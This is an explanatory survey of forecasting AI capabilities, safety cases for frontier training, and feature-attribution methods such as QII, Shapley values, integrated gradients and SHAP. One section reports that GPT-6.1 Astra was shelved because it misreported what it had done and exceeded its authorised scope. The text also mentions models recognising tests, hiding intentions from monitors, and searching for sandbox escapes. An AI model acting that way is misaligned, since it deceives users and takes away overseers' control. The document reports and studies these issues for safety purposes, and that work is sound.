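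One cause of irregular scores is the multiple-choice format. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty of predicting these scores to the probability that a model assigns to wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40 per cent. If three wrong answers get 20 per cent each, the model chooses correctly. If one wrong answer gets 50 per cent and the others 5 per cent each, the model chooses wrongly. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases, so a forecast of that loss can't determine the score.

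Researchers can instead forecast a smoother, task-specific loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that this requires a fixed set of possible answers and that the task loss may not track the performance people care about. Post-training, the training done after the main run, also adds uncertainty. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), it can make models with similar compute perform very differently.

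*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to make the forecasts instead of looking for a formula. The network uses a model's earlier task scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its accuracy forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula. It also worked for families of models it had not been trained on. But it needs a series of earlier scores, so it is less useful before a run has started. The forecaster is itself a neural network, and its low average error on past models doesn't limit its error on the next one.

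### Sudden abilities

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models show no sign of it and larger ones suddenly have it. Lourie and colleagues trace the dispute over such abilities. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models below a certain size showed no trend or scored near chance. Schaeffer and colleagues responded in 2023 that scoring the tasks differently can make some of these jumps disappear. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues described other improvements as "stubbornly emergent".

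A smooth improvement can look like a jump when a task needs many correct steps in a row. An example is a task with ten steps that each succeed independently with the same probability, where a single mistake spoils the result.

| Success rate per step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising accuracy per step from 50 to 80 per cent adds little to the final score, while raising it from 80 to 95 per cent increases the score from 11 to 60 per cent. In a test of 100 attempts, a model that gets half the steps right would probably have no successes.

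An analyst who scores each step separately can anticipate the improvement, but she still needs an accurate forecast, because a small error in the per-step rate becomes a large one over the whole task. If she expects the model to get 95 per cent of steps right, she will predict that it completes 60 per cent of ten-step tasks. If the true per-step rate is 93 per cent, it completes only 48 per cent of them, and if the rate is 97 per cent, it completes 74 per cent. The jump in completed tasks is also real for users who need all ten steps to be correct.

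The ten-step calculation doesn't explain every jump. If the success rate per step itself jumps from 50 to 95 per cent between one model and the next, scoring the steps separately leaves that jump unexplained. The calculation also doesn't explain reversals such as Hindsight Neglect, because multiplying success rates can exaggerate a steady improvement but can't turn it into a decline followed by a recovery. A jump between two single runs may also reflect chance as much as model size, since *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found a split between high-scoring and low-scoring seeds.

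### OpenAI's loss figures in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gave the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 as log-perplexity, another name for the same quantity. OpenAI measured them on a fixed sample of company code kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

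| Loss on OpenAI's code | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

The changes in loss look small. If the logarithms are natural, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 is like going from choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens to choosing among 2.1. Pachocki writes that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

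Even so, he wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive and president made a similar proposal eight days later.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the figures but doubts that loss is enough. As he reads OpenAI's chart, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly over nearly three years. He attributes almost all of that progress to post-training and to reasoning at length before answering. Pachocki concedes that such reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss. Mowshowitz also questions whether the lower loss caused the jump in mathematics,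 since many things were improving at the same time.

Companies can compare losses only if they measure them the same way. Microsoft did this by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, with the text split into tokens the same way, and reported a loss of 0.819. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also cites Google DeepMind researchers, who object that a low loss doesn't prove a model is accurate.

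The unknown floor also makes a limit hard to interpret. Suppose a developer lowers its loss from 0.76 to 0.70. This removes 23 per cent of the loss above the floor if the floor is 0.5, and 55 per cent if it is 0.65. With an unchanged training method and α = 0.05, the reduction would take about 190 times as much compute in the first case and about seven million times as much in the second. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in ability.

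### GPT-6.1 Astra

Loss and task scores are averages, and a model can improve on both while behaving worse in some situations. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services even when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes her as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

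According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved in other respects, as it was better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Jain said it remains difficult to get a model to keep working past obstacles without exceeding its permissions. A test that counts only finished tasks could therefore reward the behaviour that prevented the model's release.

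Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI hopes to use the same base model, the product of the main training run, for further reinforcement learning and later versions of GPT-6. If OpenAI succeeds, the same base model, with the same loss, will have led to both an unacceptable model and an acceptable one, so nobody could distinguish the two using a scaling law for that loss.

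Rare misconduct is also hard to find by testing. If a model exceeds its permissions in one task out of 1,000, a test of 300 tasks has a 74 per cent chance of missing it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 test tasks with no failures. Even that result is unreliable if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising them.

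### Safety cases for training

A developer that can't predict how a model will behave still has to decide whether to continue training it. One proposal is to require a safety case, which is a type of assurance case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them.

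*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that an AI developer could make to show that a system is safe. The developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls are strong enough to prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved credible. GPT-6.1 Astra's test results would weaken the argument that it is trustworthy, but the argument from outside controls could still hold.

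On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model (one of the most capable models). Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unprecedented complexity.

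The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of the technical measures:

- Developers should check training tasks for loopholes and avoid rewarding models for exploiting them.
- They should measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels that would block further training.
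- Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, since training could otherwise teach it to hide its intentions from monitors.
- Developers should use checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model from the same run, to search for ways out of its isolated environment.
- Live monitoring should alert a person and pause the run before harm occurs, and nobody should be able to alter the records afterwards.

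Mowshowitz adds that the guidelines call for written dissents and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He thinks the guidelines would greatly improve on current practice, but would not be enough for a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, and he wants an attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

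The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer needs separate arguments for using a model internally and for releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. It had also concluded that, for now, developers should train frontier models without live internet access. Developers can take that precaution without forecasting what a model will try to do, but it works only if the isolation holds against abilities the model may gain during training.

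## Quantitative Input Influence on income and arrest data

Input attribution methods can help explain why an applicant was denied a loan, which a forecast of the model's loss can't do. They give each input a number for its share in the model's output. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) presents one such method, QII. An analyst can use QII without seeing the model's weights, as long as she can run the model on inputs of her choice and has a set of records like those it works on.

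### Replacing an input with a random draw

Suppose a moving company uses a classifier to decide whom to hire. The classifier's inputs include each applicant's gender and how much weight they can lift. The two are correlated, and the classifier accepts 20 per cent of women. The company may have a legal defence if the classifier relies on lifting ability, but probably not if it relies on gender. Gender and hiring would be correlated in both cases, so that correlation doesn't show which input the classifier relies on.

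In Datta and colleagues' example, an analyst replaces every woman's recorded gender with a random value and runs the classifier again. It still accepts 20 per cent of the women. When she randomizes their lifting ability instead, it accepts more of them. She concludes that this classifier's decisions about women depend on lifting ability and not on gender.

The general definition starts with a quantity of interest Q, which is any property of the model's outputs that the analyst wants to explain. The influence of input i is

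influence(i) = Q(actual inputs) − Q(inputs with i replaced)

The replacement is a random draw from the values of input i in the records, independent of everything else about the person. The other inputs keep their actual values. In the example, Q is the share of women accepted. For a single applicant, Q could be the probability of acceptance, and for a study of discrimination, it could be the difference in acceptance rates between two groups.

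The analyst can also change where the replacements come from. To explain why the classifier rejected one applicant and accepted another, she can replace the first applicant's inputs with the second's.

### When no single input matters

A hypothetical classifier returns yes only for people who are old and have a high income. Half the population is old, half has a high income, and the two properties are independent. For a young person with a low income, the probability Q of a yes is 0. Replacing only age leaves the income low, and replacing only income leaves the person young, so Q stays at 0 in both cases. Each input therefore has an influence of 0, although both count against this person.

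Datta and colleagues therefore also define the influence of a set of inputs. To measure it, the analyst replaces all the inputs in the set at once with values drawn from a single record. With both inputs replaced, the probability of a yes is ¼, so the pair has an influence of 0 − ¼ = −¼. The minus sign means the person's actual values lower the chance of a yes.

To divide the −¼ between the two inputs, the analyst replaces them one at a time and records how much each replacement adds to the influence of the set. This amount, the input's marginal influence, depends on the order of replacement, so she averages it over all possible orders. The average is the input's Shapley value.

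| Order of replacement | Added by age | Added by income |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then income | 0 | −¼ |
| Income, then age | −¼ | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −⅛ | −⅛ |

For someone old and poor, replacing income alone gives a yes half the time, so income has an influence of −½. Income and age together still have an influence of −¼. Averaging each input's contribution over the two orders gives −⅜ for income and +⅛ for age. Low income therefore counts three times as much against an old person as against a young one, under the same rule.

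### The axioms behind the Shapley value

The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced this average in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. He proved that it is the only division that satisfies four axioms:

- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every set get equal shares.
- Dummy: an input that never adds anything gets zero.
- Efficiency: the shares add up to the influence of all the inputs together.
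- Additivity: if the quantity of interest is the sum of two others, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

For a single person, efficiency means that the shares add up to the difference between that person's result and the average result. Datta and colleagues find additivity hard to justify for influence, so they rely on a 1985 theorem by Young that replaces the dummy and additivity axioms with monotonicity. Monotonicity means that if an input adds at least as much to every set in one case as in another, its share must be at least as large. These axioms also lead to the Shapley value, so replacing them changes only the justification for the shares.

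Other averages satisfy other axioms. The Banzhaf index weights every set of other inputs equally, and its shares need not add up to the total influence. If a yes required a third independent property, also with probability ½, the total influence for someone with none of the three would be −⅛. The Shapley values would be −1/24 each, for a total of −⅛, but the Banzhaf shares would be −1/32 each, for a total of only −3/32.

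Axioms that look reasonable individually can be useless together. *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2015) studies influence measures that work directly on a table of classified records. It proves that additivity, the dummy axiom and a broader version of symmetry together force every input's influence to be zero.

### A linear score

For a linear score, the order of replacement makes no difference. Replacing input i changes the average score by the same amount whatever else the analyst has already replaced, so its Shapley value is

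wᵢ × (xᵢ − mean of input i)

The price model from the first section gives an estimate of 330,000 dollars for a twenty-year-old house of 100 square metres. If the average house is 90 square metres and thirty years old, the average estimate is 290,000 dollars. Area contributes 3,000 × 10 = 30,000 dollars to the difference, and age contributes −1,000 × (−10) = 10,000 dollars. The analyst can calculate these contributions by hand for any house.

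The formula applies to the score but not to a yes-or-no decision based on it. The rule about old people with high incomes is a linear score with a cut-off. Being old adds one point, a high income adds another, and the decision is yes at two points. Low income always contributes −½ point to the score, but its contribution to the decision is −⅛ for a young person and −⅜ for an old one.

Datta, Datta and colleagues measure an input's influence on a linear classifier by how often changing the input changes the decision. They proved that, even with the cut-off, ranking inputs by influence gives the same order as ranking them by the size of their weights, ignoring signs, if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

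### Gender in the income and arrest classifiers

Datta and colleagues tested QII on two datasets. One comes from the US census and shows whether each person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The other comes from a survey of Americans born between 1980 and 1984, which the team used to predict whether someone had ever been arrested. The team built the classifiers for the experiment, and nobody was using them to make real decisions.

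They trained four kinds of classifier on each set: logistic regression, which is a linear model; a decision tree; an ensemble of decision trees; and a kernel support vector machine (SVM), which compares each person with many stored examples. They trained each one with and without gender as an input. The table gives the results for income. Influence here is the probability that replacing gender changes a person's classification.

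| Classifier | Influence of gender, as an input | Influence, gender removed | Correlation of gender with outcome, as an input | Correlation, gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.036 | 0 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| Kernel SVM | 0.044 | 0 | 0.220 | 0.218 |
| Decision tree | 0.023 | 0 | 0.213 | 0.215 |
| Tree ensemble | 0.012 | 0 | 0.218 | 0.215 |

The zeros follow from the definition, since replacing a feature the classifier never receives can't change its output. The correlation hardly changes because other inputs carry much of the same information. On the arrest data, the SVM's correlation with gender even rose from 0.247 to 0.260 when gender was removed.

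The 0.036 figure understates how many decisions depend on gender, because a random draw often returns the person's actual gender. About two thirds of the people in the census records are men, so switching each person's recorded gender would change somewhere between about 5 and 11 per cent of logistic regression's decisions.

A classifier that doesn't receive gender can still treat men and women differently, and QII can help identify the inputs responsible. In the income classifier, replacing marital status narrowed the gap between men's and women's results by 9 percentage points, compared with 7 for replacing gender. In the arrest classifier, replacing drug history widened the gap between racial groups by 8 points. Using drug history therefore made the results more equal, even though it is correlated with race.

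The researchers also introduced a bias of known size. They gave people random postal codes and automatically assigned a negative result to everyone in the protected group who lived in certain codes. As they increased the share of biased codes, the measured influence of gender on the income data rose almost in proportion.

### Reports for individuals

For more than half of the 19,537 people examined in the income data, no input on its own influenced their classification, as with the young, poor person in the example. Reports for individuals therefore need to measure the influence of sets of inputs and use Shapley values.

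One report concerns Mr X, a 23-year-old man who was born in Vietnam, left school after the 11th grade and has never married. The tree ensemble classified him as having a low income, even though he reported capital gains of 14,344 dollars and only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above 10,000 dollars have low incomes. The inputs that counted most against him were his marital status, his relationship to the rest of his household, and his education, although he might suspect his ethnicity or country of origin.

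Such a report describes the classifier and doesn't tell Mr X how to earn more. Marrying might change his classification without changing his income.

The report on Mr Z, from the arrest data, is more troubling. The classifier predicted that he had been arrested, although he had no history of drug use or smoking. Race, year of birth and gender contributed most to that prediction.

Computing the Shapley values for a report took about 7 seconds for logistic regression, 8 for the decision tree and 9 for the ensemble, on a computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The kernel SVM took 2,522 seconds (42 minutes) because each run of that classifier is slow and the method needs many runs.

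Datta and colleagues didn't test any deep network. They left images and speech to future work because a single input there, such as one pixel, has no clear meaning.

### What the sampling guarantee covers

With 13 inputs, as in the income data, there are more than six billion possible orders, and each replacement could come from any of tens of thousands of records. The program therefore estimates influence from a random sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the bounds based on description length, an estimated probability is within ε of the exact figure with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of draws is at least

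ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

About 18,400 draws are enough to keep the error to at most 0.01 with 95 per cent probability. Datta and colleagues used 37,000. The number needed doesn't depend on the number of records or the kind of model, so the guarantee would also hold for a deep network.

The guarantee covers only the estimate of the influence. An analyst can measure gender's influence on a classifier's decisions to within 0.01 even if most of those decisions are wrong. The guarantee also doesn't limit what the classifier will do with people unlike those in the records.

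The exact influence also depends on the population from which the replacements come. If 90 per cent of people were old instead of half, replacing both inputs for the same young, poor person under the same rule would give a yes with probability 0.45, and each Shapley value would be −0.225 instead of −0.125. Influence in a linear score also depends on the population, through the mean of each input, but the analyst can read the weights separately.

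Publishing influences could reveal something about the people in the records. For most of their measures, Datta and colleagues prove that changing one record has a tiny effect, so adding a little random noise protects privacy. Small groups need more noise: for a racial group with 271 people, the noise in the measure of group disparity would exceed 0.005 about 13 per cent of the time.

### Never-married husbands and pregnant men

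The main objection to QII is that drawing inputs independently creates people who couldn't exist. In the census records, one input is marital status and another is the person's relationship to the household, such as husband or child. If the analyst replaces only marital status, some husbands are recorded as never married. These two inputs were also among the three most influential in Mr X's report.

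*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) examines permutation importance, which measures how much a model's loss rises when one input's values are shuffled among the records. In one example, the model's inputs include gender and pregnancy, and shuffling the pregnancy column makes the analyst test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. QII in effect replaces input values in the same way.

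To find out how much harm this does, Hooker and Mentch generated data from a known linear formula with ten inputs. Five inputs had a weight of 1, and two of those were strongly correlated with each other. A linear model ranked the inputs correctly. Random forests (ensembles of decision trees) and small neural networks with one hidden layer of 20 units ranked the correlated pair above the other three inputs with the same weight, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. When the inputs were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them correctly.

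The cause is extrapolation. If two inputs nearly always rise and fall together, the training data has few or no examples with one high and the other low, but shuffling creates many. A linear model applies the same formula to those combinations, while a neural network's outputs there are unpredictable, as they are for other unfamiliar inputs. In another test, where only one of two correlated inputs mattered, networks trained on similar data disagreed much more on inputs away from that data, and these fluctuations made the irrelevant input look important.

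Hooker and Mentch recommend alternatives such as shuffling an input, training a new model, and comparing the new model's accuracy with the original's. When they did this for bicycle rentals, temperature fell from one of the more important inputs to one of the least important. This shows how well the other inputs can predict rentals without temperature. It is less useful to someone responsible for the original model, which may rely heavily on temperature.

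That also limits the objection. If a forest's output depends on an irrelevant input when the combination of inputs is unusual, QII correctly shows that the forest uses it. But it would be a mistake to read the number as a fact about the world, or about how the forest treats typical people. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, go further and argue that importance measures based on unrestricted shuffling are flawed. They propose restricted versions that reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

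### Conditional replacement

To avoid creating impossible people, the analyst can draw the missing inputs only from people who share the values she keeps. A husband would then always get a marital status that husbands have. This method gives conditional Shapley values, while replacing inputs independently gives interventional (or marginal) ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two agree only when the inputs are independent, and that the difference can be large.

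Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, demonstrate a drawback of conditional replacement. Their example is a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that returns the first and ignores the second. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so the difference to explain is ½.

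| | Share of the input used | Share of the input ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | ½ | 0 |
| Conditional | ¼ | ¼ |

The ignored input gets half the credit because knowing its value reveals the other input's value. At the moving company, conditional replacement would credit gender with some influence on decisions that depend only on lifting ability, which is the confusion QII was meant to remove.

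Janzing and colleagues defend independent replacement with an argument about causes. They distinguish the facts about a person from the numbers entered into the program. Gender may affect lifting ability, or a third factor may affect both, but the numbers entered are the only causes of the program's output, and an analyst can change one without changing the others. She should therefore measure the effect of setting some inputs by drawing the rest from their distribution in the records, without conditioning on the values she set. They add that Datta and colleagues' paper already contained these ideas, at least implicitly.

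The argument is convincing if the question is what the program does with its inputs, but it doesn't show that the program's answers for impossible people matter to anyone. The experiments don't settle this either, because they use linear models and take wᵢ × (xᵢ − mean) as the correct answer, which independent replacement gives by construction.

Conditional values are also harder to compute because the analyst has to estimate how each set of inputs varies given the others. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds the results highly sensitive to sparse data. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), two software packages that estimate conditional importance don't provide confidence intervals with established guarantees.

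### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs by each kind of value, and then set the inputs to their averages one at a time in that order. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, largely because, in a linear model, an input's interventional value is exactly how much the score changes when that input moves to its average.

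Their other test used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a response to a drug that depended on 40 of the genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to include only one gene from each correlated group. They found more of the 40 genes with conditional values, because these also assign credit to correlated genes that the model left out. Interventional values worked about as well when the researchers fitted a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours.

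An applicant who wants to know how a bank's model used her data needs the interventional values, while a biologist looking for genes to test may prefer the conditional ones. Conditional values can also reveal that a model depends indirectly on an input it never received. When Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model of mortality, the index still had nonzero conditional values. Conditional values could therefore help detect a proxy for race or gender.

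Researchers still disagree about whether to use conditional or interventional values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists Aas, Jullum and Løland as defenders of conditional values for risk management. *shapr* (2025), which describes a package for computing them, warns that interventional values can mislead when inputs depend strongly on each other. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third kind, which accounts for how changing one input would change others in the world. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, recent versions of a widely used program for tree models use independent replacement by default. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts judged explanations clearest when the method drew every missing input separately, although this creates the most impossible combinations.

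The stability of conditional values can mislead someone who has to vouch for a model on unfamiliar cases. The earlier price models show why. They were fitted to two samples of sales in which area and number of rooms were closely correlated. The table gives each input's share, in dollars, for a house one standard deviation above average in both.

| | Area | Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, first sample | 44,000 | −4,000 |
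| Interventional, second sample | 16,000 | 24,000 |
| Conditional, first sample | 20,240 | 19,760 |
| Conditional, second sample | 19,960 | 20,040 |

The conditional values are calculated on the assumption that the expected value of each input, given the other, is 0.99 times the other's value. These values are almost identical for the two models, even though the models' predictions differ widely for the converted warehouse, which has a large area and few rooms. The interventional values show this difference because they depend on how each model treats combinations of inputs that are almost absent from the records.

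## Input attribution tested on deep networks

QII's developers left deep networks to later work, and by 2018 researchers had several attribution methods for these networks. But the scores from the two best-known methods, integrated gradients and SHAP, often don't let anyone predict what a network will do when an input changes.

### Integrated gradients

For the linear price model, the gradient of the estimate with respect to the inputs is the list of weights. An analyst could treat a deep network's gradient as a list of local weights, but this fails wherever the output is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single ReLU:

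f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x seems irrelevant, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and multiplies the average by the distance each input has moved:

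attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output. With several inputs, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program adds up gradients at 20 to 300 points along the line, and the analyst can check the sum of the attributions against the difference in output.

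For a linear model, the gradient is constant and the attribution is wᵢ × (xᵢ − xᵢ′). If the baseline is the average house, this is the Shapley value from the previous section.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree on nonlinear models. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero for both, and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, because that input is smaller all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. The Shapley value gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is the only method that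 satisfies certain axioms, and they prove four new versions.

The baseline also affects the result. If it is a black image, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero, even when the network relies on that pixel being black.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which explains a single output with a small linear model. This model has one yes-or-no variable z for each of the M inputs, which is 1 if the input's value is known and 0 if it is missing:

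explanation = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M

φ₀ is the average output, and the other φs are the shares of the inputs. Lundberg and Lee show that, under conditions much like the efficiency and monotonicity axioms described earlier, these shares must be Shapley values.

The most general version, Kernel SHAP, runs the network with different sets of inputs missing and fits the φs by weighted least squares. If s of the M inputs are known, the weight is

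(M − 1) / (number of sets of size s × s × (M − s))

With four inputs, a set of one or three known inputs has a weight of ¼ and a set of two has a weight of ⅛. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, so the explanation matches the network exactly on both.

Elsewhere the explanation may not match the model. In the earlier rule that outputs yes only for people who are old and have a high income, the average output is ¼, and for a young person with a low income, each input gets a share of −⅛. If we know only that the person is young, the explanation gives a ¼ − ⅛ = ⅛ chance of a yes, but the true chance is 0.

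Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional replacement, but their practical approximations assume that the inputs are independent and so replace missing inputs independently, as QII does. For deep networks, they also propose Deep SHAP, a faster version that passes shares backwards through the layers and adds a further approximation.

### Influence inside a network

Two of QII's developers, Sen and Datta, also worked on a method for units inside a network. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, split the network at a chosen layer. The first part, h, computes the layer's units z from an image, and the second part, g, computes the output from z. The influence of unit j is

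average of ∂g/∂zⱼ over a chosen distribution of images

The analyst also chooses the output to explain, as in QII. Leino and colleagues examined VGG16, a standard image classifier, using its score for "sports car" minus its score for "convertible" as the output. In most of the images, the most influential unit responded to the top of the car.

If the chosen images are real, the measure doesn't depend on the network's behavior on impossible images, so it avoids QII's problem with never-married husbands. But it doesn't satisfy completeness, and at x = 2 in the ReLU example it gives 0, like the plain gradient. Leino and colleagues argue that influence measures how sensitive the output is, while attribution divides the output among the inputs, and that both may have uses.

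They tested the measure by removing units. From a layer of 4,096 units, they kept only those with the largest positive and negative influence on one class, and used the reduced network to recognise that class. For comparison, they also chose units by their activity. The table shows the share of images of each class that the networks recognised.

| Class | Full network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activity |
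|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 14% | 71% | 21% |
| Bonnet | 62% | 92% | 77% |
| Park bench | 52% | 71% | 63% |
| Sloth bear | 36% | 75% | 44% |
| Pelican | 65% | 95% | 79% |

None of the networks wrongly assigned an image to the class. The best reduced networks used less than a quarter of the units, and about 1 per cent was sometimes enough to match the full network. The researchers tried many combinations and kept the best, so the figures may be somewhat too favourable. The results are still good evidence that the chosen units matter for the class. But one reduced network recognised five times as many chainsaws as the original, so it doesn't behave like the original.

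### Two models with the same attribution

Suppose a bank scores an applicant on her income x, which is 1 in suitable units, and uses one of these two models:

- f(x) = x
- g(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 0.75)

Both f and g give 0 at the baseline of 0 and 1 at x = 1. Completeness therefore requires integrated gradients and SHAP to attribute 1 to income in both models. If the applicant's income then rises by 0.1, f rises by 0.1, but g falls by 0.2 because it peaks at x = 0.75 and then declines. The attribution covers the whole change from the baseline, while the applicant wants to know the effect of a small change from their current income. Here the plain gradient at x = 1, which is 1 for f and −2 for g, gives the right answer.

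*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that when a model sums separate functions, one per input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

The theorem fixes an input, one of its features, and two possible behaviours of the model when that feature changes by at most δ. In the bank's case, the score might rise with income or fall. A user sees only the attribution and has to decide which behaviour the model has. Whatever rule she uses,

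specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the lowest probability that the rule is right across all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the lowest probability across all models with the second. A coin toss that ignores the model has a specificity and sensitivity of ½, so in the worst case no rule based on the attribution does better than guessing.

The two main conditions are that the baseline includes some values of the feature outside the range being asked about, and that the kind of model is flexible enough to combine either behaviour within that range with straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, because their slope is the same everywhere. In the price model, an area 10 square metres above average contributed 30,000 dollars, so the analyst can conclude that the next square metre adds 3,000 dollars.

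The proof generalises the example of f and g. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model has both, because one can adjust the model farther from the input until it has that attribution. So a model that rises near the input and one that falls there can have the same attribution. If the user's rule is to answer "rising" with probability p when she sees this attribution, she is right about the first model with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p.

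This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce such models, but attributions can mislead for simple models too. Bilodeau and colleagues consider curves of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If n = 2, the baseline values average zero and their squares average 0.75, then at x = 1 the slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.25a − 1. Their signs differ when a lies between 0.5 and 4, which happens in 31 per cent of draws.

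They also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image data sets, using ten networks per data set and 20 test examples per network. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded whether increasing the feature increased the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Then they tried to predict both results from the attributions. Predictions based on SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment.

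Simpler methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data. These were the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input). On images, every method performed close to chance. This may be less damaging than it looks, because the features were single pixels and people usually read attributions over whole regions. That reason doesn't apply to the tabular data, whose features include credit data and physical measurements.

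### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first, then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. In the bank's case, running the model once at x = 1.1 is enough to distinguish f from g.

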